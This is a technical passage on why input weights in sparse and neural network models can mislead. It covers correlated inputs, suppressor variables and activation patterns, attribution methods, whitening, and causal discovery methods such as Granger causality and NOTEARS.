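Experiments on sparse-input networks seldom include strongly correlated inputs. Du and colleagues compare LassoNet with another sparse network and with their own method. In one experiment, they set the correlation between inputs $j$ and $k$ to $\rho^{|j-k|}$ and raise $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5. Even at the highest setting, the correlation is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for inputs two places apart and 0.03 for those five places apart. Zhao and Yu proved that the irrepresentable condition always holds for this pattern. The experiment therefore doesn't test how these networks behave when inputs are near copies.

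LassoNet can select inputs inaccurately even when they are uncorrelated. Du and colleagues' main simulations used 2,000 observations and independent inputs, five of which were relevant. When the target was a weighted sum of squares, LassoNet selected the right inputs almost perfectly, even out of 1,000. For four more complicated targets, its accuracy fell substantially as the number of inputs grew. Correlation may therefore not be the only cause of a poor result on correlated data.

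Correlation can make the linear lasso select many irrelevant inputs even when the irrepresentable condition holds. *Estimating the False Discovery Rate of Variable Selection* (2024) simulates 600 observations of 200 inputs, 20 of them relevant. With independent inputs, a λ somewhat larger than the best one for prediction gave both accurate predictions and a reliable selection. When the inputs had the same kind of correlation pattern as in Du and colleagues' experiment, but with $\rho = 0.8$, more than 40% of the selected inputs were irrelevant in every model that predicted competitively. The condition guarantees correct selection only with unlimited data, and 600 observations were evidently far from enough.

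Correlated inputs also cause problems for methods that train many models on small random subsets of the inputs. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) studies a method that draws an input more often if it has been useful before. In simulations with one relevant input and one irrelevant input correlated with it, the method drew the irrelevant input more often as the correlation rose. This makes sense because the correlated input is useful whenever the subset doesn't contain the relevant one.

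### Grouping inputs, and what it costs

When the data can't separate two inputs, a researcher can assess them as a group. One way is to group highly correlated inputs and apply a single group lasso penalty to all the columns in each group, so that they are kept or removed together. This supports a weaker but safer claim, such as that lung damage is related to at least one of the smoking indicators. The main drawback is the loss of detail, because one relevant input is enough to keep the whole group. The grouping also depends on a threshold. If $x_1$ correlates strongly with $x_2$ and $x_2$ with $x_3$, all three may end up in the same group even though $x_1$ and $x_3$ are much less correlated.

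Replacing each group with its average is simpler and works well for repeated measurements. In the smoking example, the average of the two inputs gets a weight of $\tfrac23$ and predicts just as well as the separate inputs. But averaging can destroy information. The heat flowing through a wall is proportional to the difference between the temperatures on its two sides. If those temperatures have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, they look redundant, yet their average is uncorrelated with the heat flow. The lasso can also lose this information. With everything standardised, the correct weights are 7.07 and −7.07, but each temperature alone has a correlation of only 0.07 with the heat flow in absolute value, so the lasso sets both weights to zero at λ = 0.1.

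The elastic net, which combines the lasso with a ridge penalty, keeps correlated inputs together without requiring the groups to be specified in advance. This makes the selection more stable, but it can give weight to irrelevant inputs. Suppose $y = x_1$, and $x_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. With unlimited data, the lasso at any λ below 1 selects only $x_1$. A ridge penalty of $\tfrac14(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, added to half the mean squared error, gives a weight of 0.48 to $x_1$ and 0.31 to $x_2$. *Accept-Reject Lasso* points out that neither the elastic net nor the group lasso can distinguish correlated inputs that are redundant from those that are not.

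*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) instead gives observations different weights during training to make the inputs less correlated. This reduces the effective sample size. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs, each "yes" half the time, agree in 95% of cases. To make them uncorrelated, the 5% of cases where they disagree must receive half of the total weight, which reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 observations to about 190. If the inputs always agree, no weighting can separate them.

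A researcher can also keep the inputs separate and report which ones are interchangeable. After training, the researcher replaces a selected input with one of its close correlates, trains again, and lists both if the predictions on held-out data are about equally good. For the smoking data, the researcher would report that the questionnaire alone and the finger staining alone predict lung damage about equally well, and that the two together do better. This keeps the detail that grouping loses, but it requires many more training runs and a rule for what counts as equally good. Five groups of three interchangeable inputs already give $3^5 = 243$ equally good selections, so listing the five groups is better than listing every combination.

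None of these methods shows which input in a correlated group the target really depends on. Finding out requires observations in which the inputs differ, such as data on smokers who clean their fingers, or a more exact measurement of the suspected cause.

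## Non-zero weights on inputs unrelated to the target

Finger staining is related to lung damage, even though it doesn't cause it. A network can also give a large weight to a suppressor, an input that has no relation to the target on its own but cancels noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a reading is more informative alongside the patient's age, and the best model gives age a non-zero weight.

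### A distractor shared by two sensors

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the mechanism with two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up a signal $s$ and a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the distractor:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Let the target $s$ be 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $d$ be independent Gaussian noise with variance 4. The first sensor measures $x_1 = s + d$ and the second measures $x_2 = d$. The best weights are $(1, -1)$, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second sensor is independent of the target. The best linear prediction from the first sensor alone leaves 80% of the target's variance unexplained, and adding the second sensor reduces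 this to zero.

A network can compute the same function with two ReLU units:

$$\operatorname{relu}(x_1 - x_2) - \operatorname{relu}(x_2 - x_1) = x_1 - x_2.$$

Both input columns have norm 1.41. The output changes with $x_2$, and more data would not reduce the weight, so the column of $x_2$ is not a result of the cancelling paths, inactive units or chance correlations that produced misleading columns in earlier examples. A group lasso can ensure that every non-zero column belongs to an input the network uses, but it would keep $x_2$ because the network uses it. Stability selection would also keep $x_2$, because $x_2$ is useful in every half of the data.

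### An unrelated input with the larger weight

In a second example, Haufe and colleagues separate two classes, such as imagined movements of the left and right hand. The averages of $(x_1, x_2)$ are $(1.5, 0)$ in one class and $(-1.5, 0)$ in the other, so only $x_1$ differs between them. Within each class, the inputs are Gaussian with covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

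For classes like these, the best possible classifier is linear, and its weights are the inverse of $\Sigma$ times the difference between the class averages:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.1 \\ 14.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the unrelated input gets twice the weight of the informative one. In the sample that Haufe and colleagues drew, the correlation with the class was 0.83 for $x_1$, 0.04 for $x_2$ and 0.92 for the combination $x_1 + 2x_2$. The 0.04 arose by chance, since the class averages imply a correlation of exactly zero.

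The combination works because noise that raises $x_1$ tends to lower $x_2$. Adding $2x_2$ to $x_1$ reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the distance between the classes unchanged, so the error rate falls from about 7% to 1%.

The 1:2 ratio of the weights depends partly on the inputs' units. The standard deviation of $x_1$ is 1.81 and that of $x_2$ is 0.39, so after standardising, the weight on $x_2$ is 0.43 times as large as the weight on $x_1$. With one informative input and one suppressor, this standardised ratio equals the absolute correlation between the two inputs, so it can't exceed 1.

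With more inputs, deleting those with small weights can remove the signal. Suppose ten sensors each record $s + d$ plus their own noise of variance 1, and an eleventh records only $d$. The best standardised weights are 0.22 for each of the ten and $-1.82$ for the eleventh. A cut-off of 0.3 would delete all ten sensors that contain the signal and keep only the eleventh.

### From weights to activation patterns

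The weights specify how to combine the inputs to recover the signal. To find out which inputs contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues reverse the direction of the model. Let $\hat s = w^\top x$ be the model's output, with all variables centred on zero, and write the inputs as

$$x = a\hat s + \varepsilon,$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. The vector $a$ is the activation pattern. Its entries measure how strongly, and with which sign, the recovered signal appears in each input.

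To find $a$, take the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$. The right side gives $a\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)$, because $\varepsilon$ contributes nothing. The left side gives $\operatorname{Cov}(x, w^\top x) = \Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. So

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}.$$

In the second example, the difference between the classes adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance of $x_1$. With weights $(1, 2)$,

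$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of $\hat s$ is also 2.67, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$, and the suppressor correctly gets zero. The two-sensor example gives $(1, 0)$ as well.

For an ordinary least-squares model with one target, the pattern $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance of each input with the target. As Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, you can calculate this without fitting a model. The pattern is more useful when the signal is unrecorded and an algorithm must extract it from the data.

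Haufe and colleagues tested classifier weights and activation patterns on simulated recordings from an 8-by-8 grid of sensors. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. Over 100 data sets, three versions of a linear classifier all put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained no signal. These weights were so stable that a significance test would have found them significant. The correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The correlation between the activation patterns and the true signal pattern was between 0.96 and 0.99.

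They also compared the weights with the activation patterns on real scalp recordings from a resting person, from which an algorithm extracted five brain rhythms. A single source in the brain should produce a smooth field across the scalp. The activation patterns correlated with such a field at 0.96 to 0.98, and the weights at 0.27 to 0.56. The weights were largest over the middle of the head even for rhythms that came from the back.

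The accuracy of an activation pattern depends on the model it is computed from. If noise remains in $\hat s$, the inputs that contain this noise also appear in the pattern.

### What a penalty does to a suppressor

Although a penalty removes unhelpful inputs, Haufe and colleagues argue that it doesn't solve the problem, because having few non-zero weights doesn't imply that few inputs contain the signal. A model may use few non-zero weights to recover a signal that many sensors contain, or many to recover a signal that only one contains.

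A strong enough penalty can nevertheless remove a suppressor. In the second example with standardised variables, the lasso drops $x_2$ at any $\lambda$ above 0.25 and keeps $x_1$ until $\lambda$ reaches 0.83. But a penalty of 0.25 would also drop any independent input whose correlation with the target is below 0.25. The lasso keeps or drops an input according to how much it improves the prediction, and a suppressor can improve it as much as a weakly informative input does.

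As a ridge penalty grows, the weights instead become proportional to the inputs' covariances with the target, so the suppressor's share of the weight disappears. But applying the correction to these weights gives a pattern proportional to $(3.27, -0.30)$, in which the suppressor has a non-zero entry. Haufe and colleagues still recommend regularisation when data are scarce, with a strength chosen for accurate prediction, because a better estimate of the signal gives a better pattern. Someone who expects the signal to appear in only a few inputs can apply the lasso penalty to the pattern instead of the weights.

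### Why the correction fails on a network's input weights

In a network, different input columns can produce the same function. The two-unit network above computes $x_1 - x_2$, and so does

$$\operatorname{relu}(x_1) - \operatorname{relu}(-x_1) - \operatorname{relu}(x_2) + \operatorname{relu}(-x_2).$$

Suppose we multiply the input weights of each hidden unit by the data covariance. In the two-unit network, the unit with weights $(1, -1)$ gives

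$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the other unit gives $(-1, 0)$, so $x_2$ gets zero throughout. In the four-unit network, the unit with weights $(0, 1)$ gives $(4, 4)$, so $x_2$ does not get zero. The result depends on how the network computes the function.

We can avoid this by using the covariance of each input with the network's output, which is the same for both networks. But a covariance, like a linear model, misses $x^2$ when $x$ is symmetric around zero. For non-linear models, Haufe and colleagues suggest the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which averages the output over all observations with a given value of $x_j$ and takes the standard deviation of these averages as $x_j$ varies. FIRM detects $x^2$ and assigns zero to the suppressor. However, like a sum of one-input curves,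 it misses both inputs of $x_1x_2$ when they are independent and symmetric around zero.

Two newer methods extend activation patterns. PatternGAM extends them to sums of curves that each depend on one input, and PatternLocal to explanations of single predictions. Both work for non-linear models under stated conditions.

### The statistical association property

The April 2026 revision of *Explainable AI needs formalization* turns the problem into a formal requirement. An attribution method assigns each input $x_j$ an importance score $e_j$. The method has the statistical association property if a non-zero score always indicates that the input and the target $y$ are statistically associated:

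$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y.$$

The requirement concerns marginal dependence and, with finite data, applies only to scores that are significantly different from zero. It doesn't require every dependent input to have a non-zero score, so a method that gives every input a score of zero would satisfy it. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient.

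They list eleven methods that can violate it. The table shows each method applied to the best model of the two-sensor example, $f = x_1 - x_2$. For scores that depend on the observation, the table uses $s = 1$ and $d = -1$, which gives $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -1$ and an output of 1.

| Method | What it measures | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | 1 | −1 |
| LIME | weights of a linear model fitted around one observation | 1 | −1 |
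| LRP and DTD | relevance passed back through the layers; for linear models, the weights | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | slopes added up on the way from zero to the observation | 0 | 1 |
| Partial dependence plot | average output with one input held at its value | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, marginal | each input's share of the prediction, treating inputs as independent | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, conditional | the same, allowing for related inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
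| Counterfactuals | smallest change that brings the output to zero | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error after shuffling the input | 10 | 8 |
| Pixel flipping | rise in squared error after setting the input to zero | 5 | 4 |
| Shapley value | each input's share of the variance a linear model explains | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Three methods give no credit to the suppressor, the sensor that contains no signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a general version of this two-input problem. Activation patterns and FIRM both give the suppressor zero. The Shapley value averages what an input adds over all orders of including the inputs, and its result depends on the quantity being shared out. It gives the suppressor zero when that quantity is the explained variance, calculated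 using only the full model's weights, without refitting smaller models. All three methods use the distribution of the training data, whereas a gradient uses only the model. But using the distribution doesn't guarantee a zero, since conditional SHAP also uses it and still gives the suppressor half the credit.

### Whitening the inputs

Suppressors require correlated inputs, so another possible solution is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening replaces the inputs with linear mixtures that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Several versions keep each new input as close as possible to one of the original inputs, so that researchers can still assign its score to a particular sensor or pixel.

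In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested 16 attribution methods with five such transforms on linear classifiers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks. The models had to distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped figures in 8-by-8-pixel images. Smoothing the background noise made neighbouring pixels correlated, so pixels outside a figure could help cancel the noise inside it. The researchers then measured how well the highest-scoring pixels matched the figure.

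Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation, which all use the correlations between all pixels at once, brought average performance close to that on images with uncorrelated noise. The other two transforms helped less. The result of Cholesky whitening depends on the arbitrary order in which it processes the pixels. Partial regression replaces each pixel with the part that the others can't predict, which doesn't make the pixels fully uncorrelated. Even with symmetric orthogonalisation, the improvement was inconsistent across the 16 attribution methods.

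In Clark and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a two-input problem, only partial regression gave the suppressor zero weight. The example with weights $(1, 2)$ shows why. Predicting $x_1$ from $x_2$ gives $-2x_2$, so the unpredicted part of $x_1$ is $x_1 + 2x_2$. This is already the best classifier, so the second input adds nothing. But they warn that this doesn't extend to larger problems. When many pixels contain the figure, removing from each one what the others predict also removes part of the figure.

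Sphering turns the second input of the same example into about $0.22x_1 + 2.85x_2$. This mixture has a correlation of 0.33 with the class, although $x_2$ has none. The non-zero weight correctly indicates that the mixture is associated with the class, but a reader who attributes the weight to $x_2$ will again wrongly conclude that $x_2$ is related to the class. With 64 pixels, the transforms apparently spread the signal little enough for the scores to improve, but this isn't guaranteed for other data.

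### Importance that comes from the test image

Attribution methods can also highlight an input for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was informative about the class. In the second, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, and in the third, it appeared on none. They applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark.

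The watermarked area received about twice the average importance in all three settings, including when training used no watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%, even though the networks had learned different things. The network trained with informative watermarks had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

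The scores even depended on how the images were encoded. When the researchers used high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

The experiment used one network design and did not examine input weights. The norm of an input's weight column is the same for every test image, so a bright watermark can't increase it. A bright watermark can increase scores that multiply a slope by the input's value, so replacing weights with such scores can introduce a new error.

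### Causal context for Shapley values

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that correcting the scores of suppressors requires knowledge of how the data arose. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y = 1$, or not, $Y = 0$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast is independent of diabetes in this model. But under these assumptions, a glucose reading of 130 implies a 97% probability of diabetes after 30 grams of carbohydrates and only 21% after 60 grams. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative influence on diabetes, as if a large breakfast protected against it.

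Their causal version of the Shapley value changes how the other inputs enter the calculation. An ordinary Shapley value measures how much $C$ changes the prediction among patients observed to have a certain glucose level. The causal version measures this after an intervention has set the glucose level. That level no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates give no information about $Y$ and get a score of zero. The benefit of knowing about breakfast counts towards the importance of glucose instead.

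The same effect can reverse the sign of the influence assigned to an input that is related to the target. In a second simulation, a high body mass index increases the risk of diabetes, and the inputs also include two blood sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values gave body mass index a negative influence, while the causal version gave it a positive one.

The method needs a causal graph, which is often what someone reading input weights hopes to discover. It also takes a lot of computation, because each additional input doubles the number of combinations of other inputs to consider, and each combination requires fitting two models. With 20 inputs, each score involves more than 500,000 combinations.

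### Marginal or conditional dependence as the standard

A suppressor is conditionally dependent on the target, as Wilming and colleagues state in their definition, so its non-zero weight is an error only if weights should show marginal dependence. A doctor who has a patient's glucose reading, for example, still needs to know about breakfast. In the two-sensor example, $x_2$ determines the target completely once $x_1$ is known. If both sensors recorded their values one step before the target, $x_2$ would also Granger-cause it, because leaving $x_2$ out would raise the error variance of the best linear prediction from 0 to 0.8. The non-zero weight would then be correct evidence of Granger causality, which is what most time-series methods are used to detect.

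Activation patterns make the opposite kind of mistake when the question concerns conditional dependence. In the system where respiration drives both heart rate and blood pressure, the best weights for predicting blood pressure are 1 for respiration and 0 for heart rate. Their activation pattern is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

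The pattern ranks heart rate and respiration equally. This is correct for marginal dependence, but it would mislead someone deciding which measurements to stop taking.

The statistical association property also excludes inputs that matter only in combination. In the earlier example with two fair coins, any method with the property must assign both coins zero importance. Martin and Haufe consider measures that assess inputs one at a time insufficient for this reason. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem and left the definition of importance for interacting inputs to future work.

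The argument for the property is strongest when the aim is discovery. A laboratory that looks for the brain signal at the second sensor will find only heartbeat, however large the sensor's weight. The argument is less decisive when the aim is to check a model. A hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex because the attribute predicts performance, or because it helps remove the influence of sex from another input. Scores with the property could distinguish these cases, but in the second case they wouldn't show that the model uses the attribute at all. A suppressor also doesn't always need to be removed. In the watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues, the network trained with equally common watermarks had an AUROC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images.

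It is less clear how often suppressors mislead in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, used real recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain. They split a period of rest into two artificial conditions and added a known signal to some electrodes in one condition. Two kinds of linear classifier gave misleadingly high weights to electrodes without the signal only when the signal was weak, and those electrodes rarely ranked among the top ten. Testing each electrode separately, which should reveal marginal dependence, also produced false positives, mostly when the signal was strong.

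The two-sensor example suggests why a strong signal helps. With the same distractor, the suppressor's standardised weight falls from 0.89 to 0.20 times that of the informative sensor when the signal increases from $\pm1$ to $\pm10$. In the grid simulation of Haufe and colleagues, the distractor was six times as strong as the signal, which favours suppressors. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlation between electrodes that creates suppressors, so their result may not apply to recordings with more shared noise.

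A researcher doesn't have to choose one standard for every question. Testing each input's relation to the target separately, and comparing the result with the weights of a well-trained network, distinguishes four cases:

| | Related to the target on its own | Unrelated on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-zero weight** | the sensor with signal and distractor | the sensor with only the distractor; either coin |
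| **Zero weight** | heart rate, when respiration is an input | an irrelevant input |

The upper right cell contains both suppressors and interacting inputs, and we can't always tell them apart from data alone. If heads is coded as 1 and tails as $-1$, and the target $y$ is 1 when the coins $x_1$ and $x_2$ match and $-1$ when they differ, then $y = x_1x_2$, and therefore also $x_1 = yx_2$. The same records could come from a sensor $x_1$ that measures a signal $y$, with a distractor $x_2$ that flips the sensor's sign half the time. The best network is the same for both systems, even though $x_2$ helps to produce the target in the first and only disturbs a measurement in the second.

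## From a predictive link to a causal one

A cause comes before its effects, so time series seem to help distinguish causal systems that would otherwise produce identical records. But one series can precede another without causing it.

### A hidden driver with two delays

In the earlier example, unrecorded respiration affected heart rate after one step and blood pressure after two, so heart rate predicted blood pressure without affecting it. The direction of this link depends only on the delays. Suppose the heart monitor delivers its readings two steps late, so the recorded value is $H_{t-2} = R_{t-3} + \varepsilon_{t-2}$. This reverses the link. The previous blood pressure, $B_{t-1} = R_{t-3} + \eta_{t-1}$, now predicts the recorded heart rate, which no longer predicts blood pressure.

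Equal delays don't solve the problem if the hidden driver changes slowly. Suppose the driver has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values, and $x$ and $y$ each record the driver's previous value plus independent noise of variance 1. Predicting $y_t$ from $y_{t-1}$ alone gives an error variance of 1.60. Adding $x_{t-1}$ lowers it to 1.46, because two noisy readings give a better estimate of the driver than one. The same holds with $x$ and $y$ swapped, so each series Granger-causes the other, although neither affects the other.

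As Elvira notes, Granger causality, linear models with a lasso, and PCMCI (a method based on independence tests) all assume that no common cause is missing from the data. The methods tsFCI and LPCMCI drop this assumption. They can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause, but they can't recover the hidden series or its links.

Finding the same link in many data sets does not show that it is causal either. If respiration acts on the body in the same way in every hospital, heart rate will predict blood pressure with the same weight of ½ in each one. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) makes the general point that when the effects of a hidden driver are stable, the false links it creates are as stable as the true ones.

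### Slow sampling

A hidden variable can also be the unrecorded values of a series that the researcher did record. Take a chain in which $a$ drives $b$ and $b$ drives $c$, each after one step:

$$b_t = a_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad c_t = b_{t-1} + n_t,$$

where $a$, $e$ and $n$ are independent noises of variance 1. Sampled at every step, the data show the two true links. Now suppose the device keeps only every second value. The link from $a$ to $b$ disappears, because $a_{t-1}$ is missing and $a_{t-2}$ carries no information about $b_t$. The link from $b$ to $c$ disappears for the same reason. But $c_t = a_{t-2} + e_{t-1} + n_t$, and $a_{t-2}$ is in the record, so $a$ lowers the error variance for $c$ from 3 to 2.

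The slow record therefore contains one link, from $a$ to $c$, which is not a causal edge because holding $b$ fixed would stop $a$ from affecting $c$. Someone who wanted to influence $c$ might also conclude that changing $b$ would not help, although $b$ is the only variable that acts on $c$ directly.

Alexandre and Finc observed a similar error in their simulated recordings, where skin conductance drove one brain signal, which drove a second. In all the recordings without simulated mixing between electrodes, a standard linear model on common time grids indicated a direct link from skin conductance to the second brain signal. Their method, which uses each signal's original samples, did so in 2%.

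### Inputs that are effects of the target

In data without a time order, an input may be an effect of the target. Suppose exposure to a virus, $z$, determines the severity of an infection, $y = z + e$, and severity determines body temperature, $x = y + n$, with all three sources of variation independent and of variance 1. The best prediction of severity is

$$\hat y = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 x.$$

Exposure, the cause, and temperature, the symptom, get equal weights. If the noise in temperature has a variance of only ¼, the weights become 0.2 for exposure and 0.8 for temperature. But a drug that lowered the temperature would not affect the infection.

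Using only past inputs rules out reverse causation if the dates are right, but records often show when someone noticed an event instead of when it happened. For example, a blood value from the month before a diagnosis can already be an effect of the disease.

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) works out which causal claims such models support. An encoding model predicts each brain measurement from the experimental condition, and a decoding model predicts the condition from all the measurements together. A measurement is relevant to the encoding model if it is marginally dependent on the condition, and to the decoding model if it is dependent on the condition given the other measurements.

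The rules also depend on whether the condition is a stimulus that comes before the brain activity, such as a sound, or a response that comes after it, such as a hand movement. They assume unlimited data and faithfulness, which means that variables are never independent only because effects happen to cancel exactly.

| Condition | Model | A relevant measurement | An irrelevant measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
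| Stimulus | encoding | is an effect of the stimulus | is not an effect |
| Stimulus | decoding | may or may not be an effect | may or may not be an effect |
| Response | encoding | is a cause of the response or shares a cause with it | is not a cause |
| Response | decoding | may or may not be a cause | may or may not be a cause |

Both answers are clear only in the top row. If a measurement is related to the stimulus, then the stimulus affects the measurement, the measurement affects the stimulus, or a common cause affects both. The experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, which rules out the last two.

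Weichwald and colleagues give two counterexamples for decoding models. If the stimulus $S$ and a second measurement $x_2$ both affect $x_1$, then $x_2$ is relevant because it helps to interpret $x_1$, even though $S$ doesn't affect $x_2$. The distractor in the suppressor example was such a measurement. If instead $S$ affects $x_1$ and $x_1$ affects $x_2$, then $x_2$ is irrelevant once $x_1$ is known, even though it is an effect of the stimulus.

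A network that predicts a target from recorded inputs is a decoding model, so knowing exactly which inputs it needs doesn't settle which of them are causes. Combining it with an encoding model can reveal more. If the stimulus affects a measurement that is irrelevant for decoding, the effect must be indirect, because a directly affected measurement would help decode the stimulus whatever other measurements were included. Weichwald and colleagues applied this reasoning to scalp recordings from people told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that the instruction changed rhythms in some higher brain areas only through other parts of the cortex, but directly affected rhythms over the movement areas, the visual areas, or both.

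They also discuss a published claim that the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, improves memory by acting on the hippocampus. The claim implies that amygdala activity is related to memory, and that the relation disappears once hippocampal activity is known. Both findings would support the claim, but they would be just as likely if the hippocampus drove both the amygdala and memory.

### Reading a causal graph from the weights

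Some methods try to find the direction of every link by fitting all the variables at once. In NOTEARS, a linear method (Zheng et al., 2018), a non-zero weight $w_{kj}$ in the equation for variable $j$ stands for a link from variable $k$ to variable $j$.

Ordinary regression would usually give links in both directions, since if $x_1$ predicts $x_2$, then $x_2$ also predicts $x_1$. NOTEARS therefore minimises the total squared error plus a lasso penalty, under the condition that the graph has no cycles. For $d$ variables, the condition is

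$$h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\bigl(e^{W \circ W}\bigr) - d = 0,$$

where $W \circ W$ contains the squared weights and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The diagonal of the $k$th power of $W \circ W$ adds up the products of squared weights along all round trips of $k$ links. The exponential combines all the powers, so $h$ is zero only if no round trip exists. With two variables and weights of 0.5 in both directions, $h$ is about 0.06, and it reaches zero only when one of the weights does.

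Earlier methods searched through graphs one by one, and the number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Since $h$ is smooth, gradient methods can change all the weights together. The algorithm increases the penalty on cycles until $h$ is almost zero, then deletes the weights below a cut-off. It may stop at a local minimum, but Zheng and colleagues found that on graphs of ten variables its solutions were often close to the best one found by an exact search. But with only 20 samples, even the best-scoring weights were far from the true ones.

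In the network version, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2020, the norm of input column $k$ in the network for variable $j$ replaces $|w_{kj}|$, and the same function $h$ prevents cycles.

The condition on $h$ forces the method to choose a direction, but identifying the causal direction requires assumptions. The usual theory assumes that no common cause is missing and that the true graph has no cycles, so the method will miss at least one true link in a system with feedback. The theory also needs assumptions under which only one graph could have produced the data, a property called identifiability.

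When the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, several graphs can usually fit the data equally well. If the noise is independent and additive, the graph generally becomes identifiable when the noise isn't Gaussian, the functions are nonlinear, or all the noise variances are equal.

A curved relationship can reveal which variable is the cause, because often only the effect can be written as a function of the other variable plus independent noise. Suppose $x_2 = x_1^2$ plus a little independent noise. The spread of $x_2$ is the same for every value of $x_1$. But $x_1$ is near 2 or $-2$ when $x_2$ is 4, and near 0 when $x_2$ is 0. Its spread changes with $x_2$, so $x_1$ can't be written as a function of $x_2$ plus independent noise.

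Identifiability means that the data contain enough information to determine the graph. It doesn't guarantee that minimising squared error will find that graph.

In the immune-cell data described earlier, the network version found 13 links. Seven agreed with the accepted network, including the links from raf to mek and from mek to erk, which are part of a well-known signalling chain. Three joined the right pairs but in the wrong direction, and three joined pairs that have no link in the accepted network. The method missed 10 links entirely.

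Of the 13 links, 10 joined a correct pair of proteins, and 7 of those 10 had the right direction. If the directions were chosen at random, at least 7 of the 10 would be right about 17% of the time. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the method finds related proteins, but weak evidence that it finds the direction of their influence.

### How units decide the direction

Squared error depends on units, so the direction of a link can depend on them too. Let $x_1$ have variance 1 and let $x_2 = x_1 + n$, where the noise $n$ also has variance 1. A graph with the link $x_1 \to x_2$ leaves $x_1$ unexplained, with an error of 1, and predicts $x_2$ with an error of 1. The reverse graph leaves $x_2$ unexplained, with an error of 2, and predicts $x_1$ with an error of 0.5.

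| Scale | Total error for $x_1 \to x_2$ | Total error for $x_2 \to x_1$ | Direction with the lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | $x_1 \to x_2$ |
| $x_2$ divided by 10 | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 | $x_2 \to x_1$ |
| both standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | neither |

The change happens when we divide $x_2$ by $\sqrt2$, which makes the two variances equal. With two variables, least squares always identifies the one with the smaller variance as the cause. Recording a length in metres instead of centimetres can therefore reverse a causal arrow.

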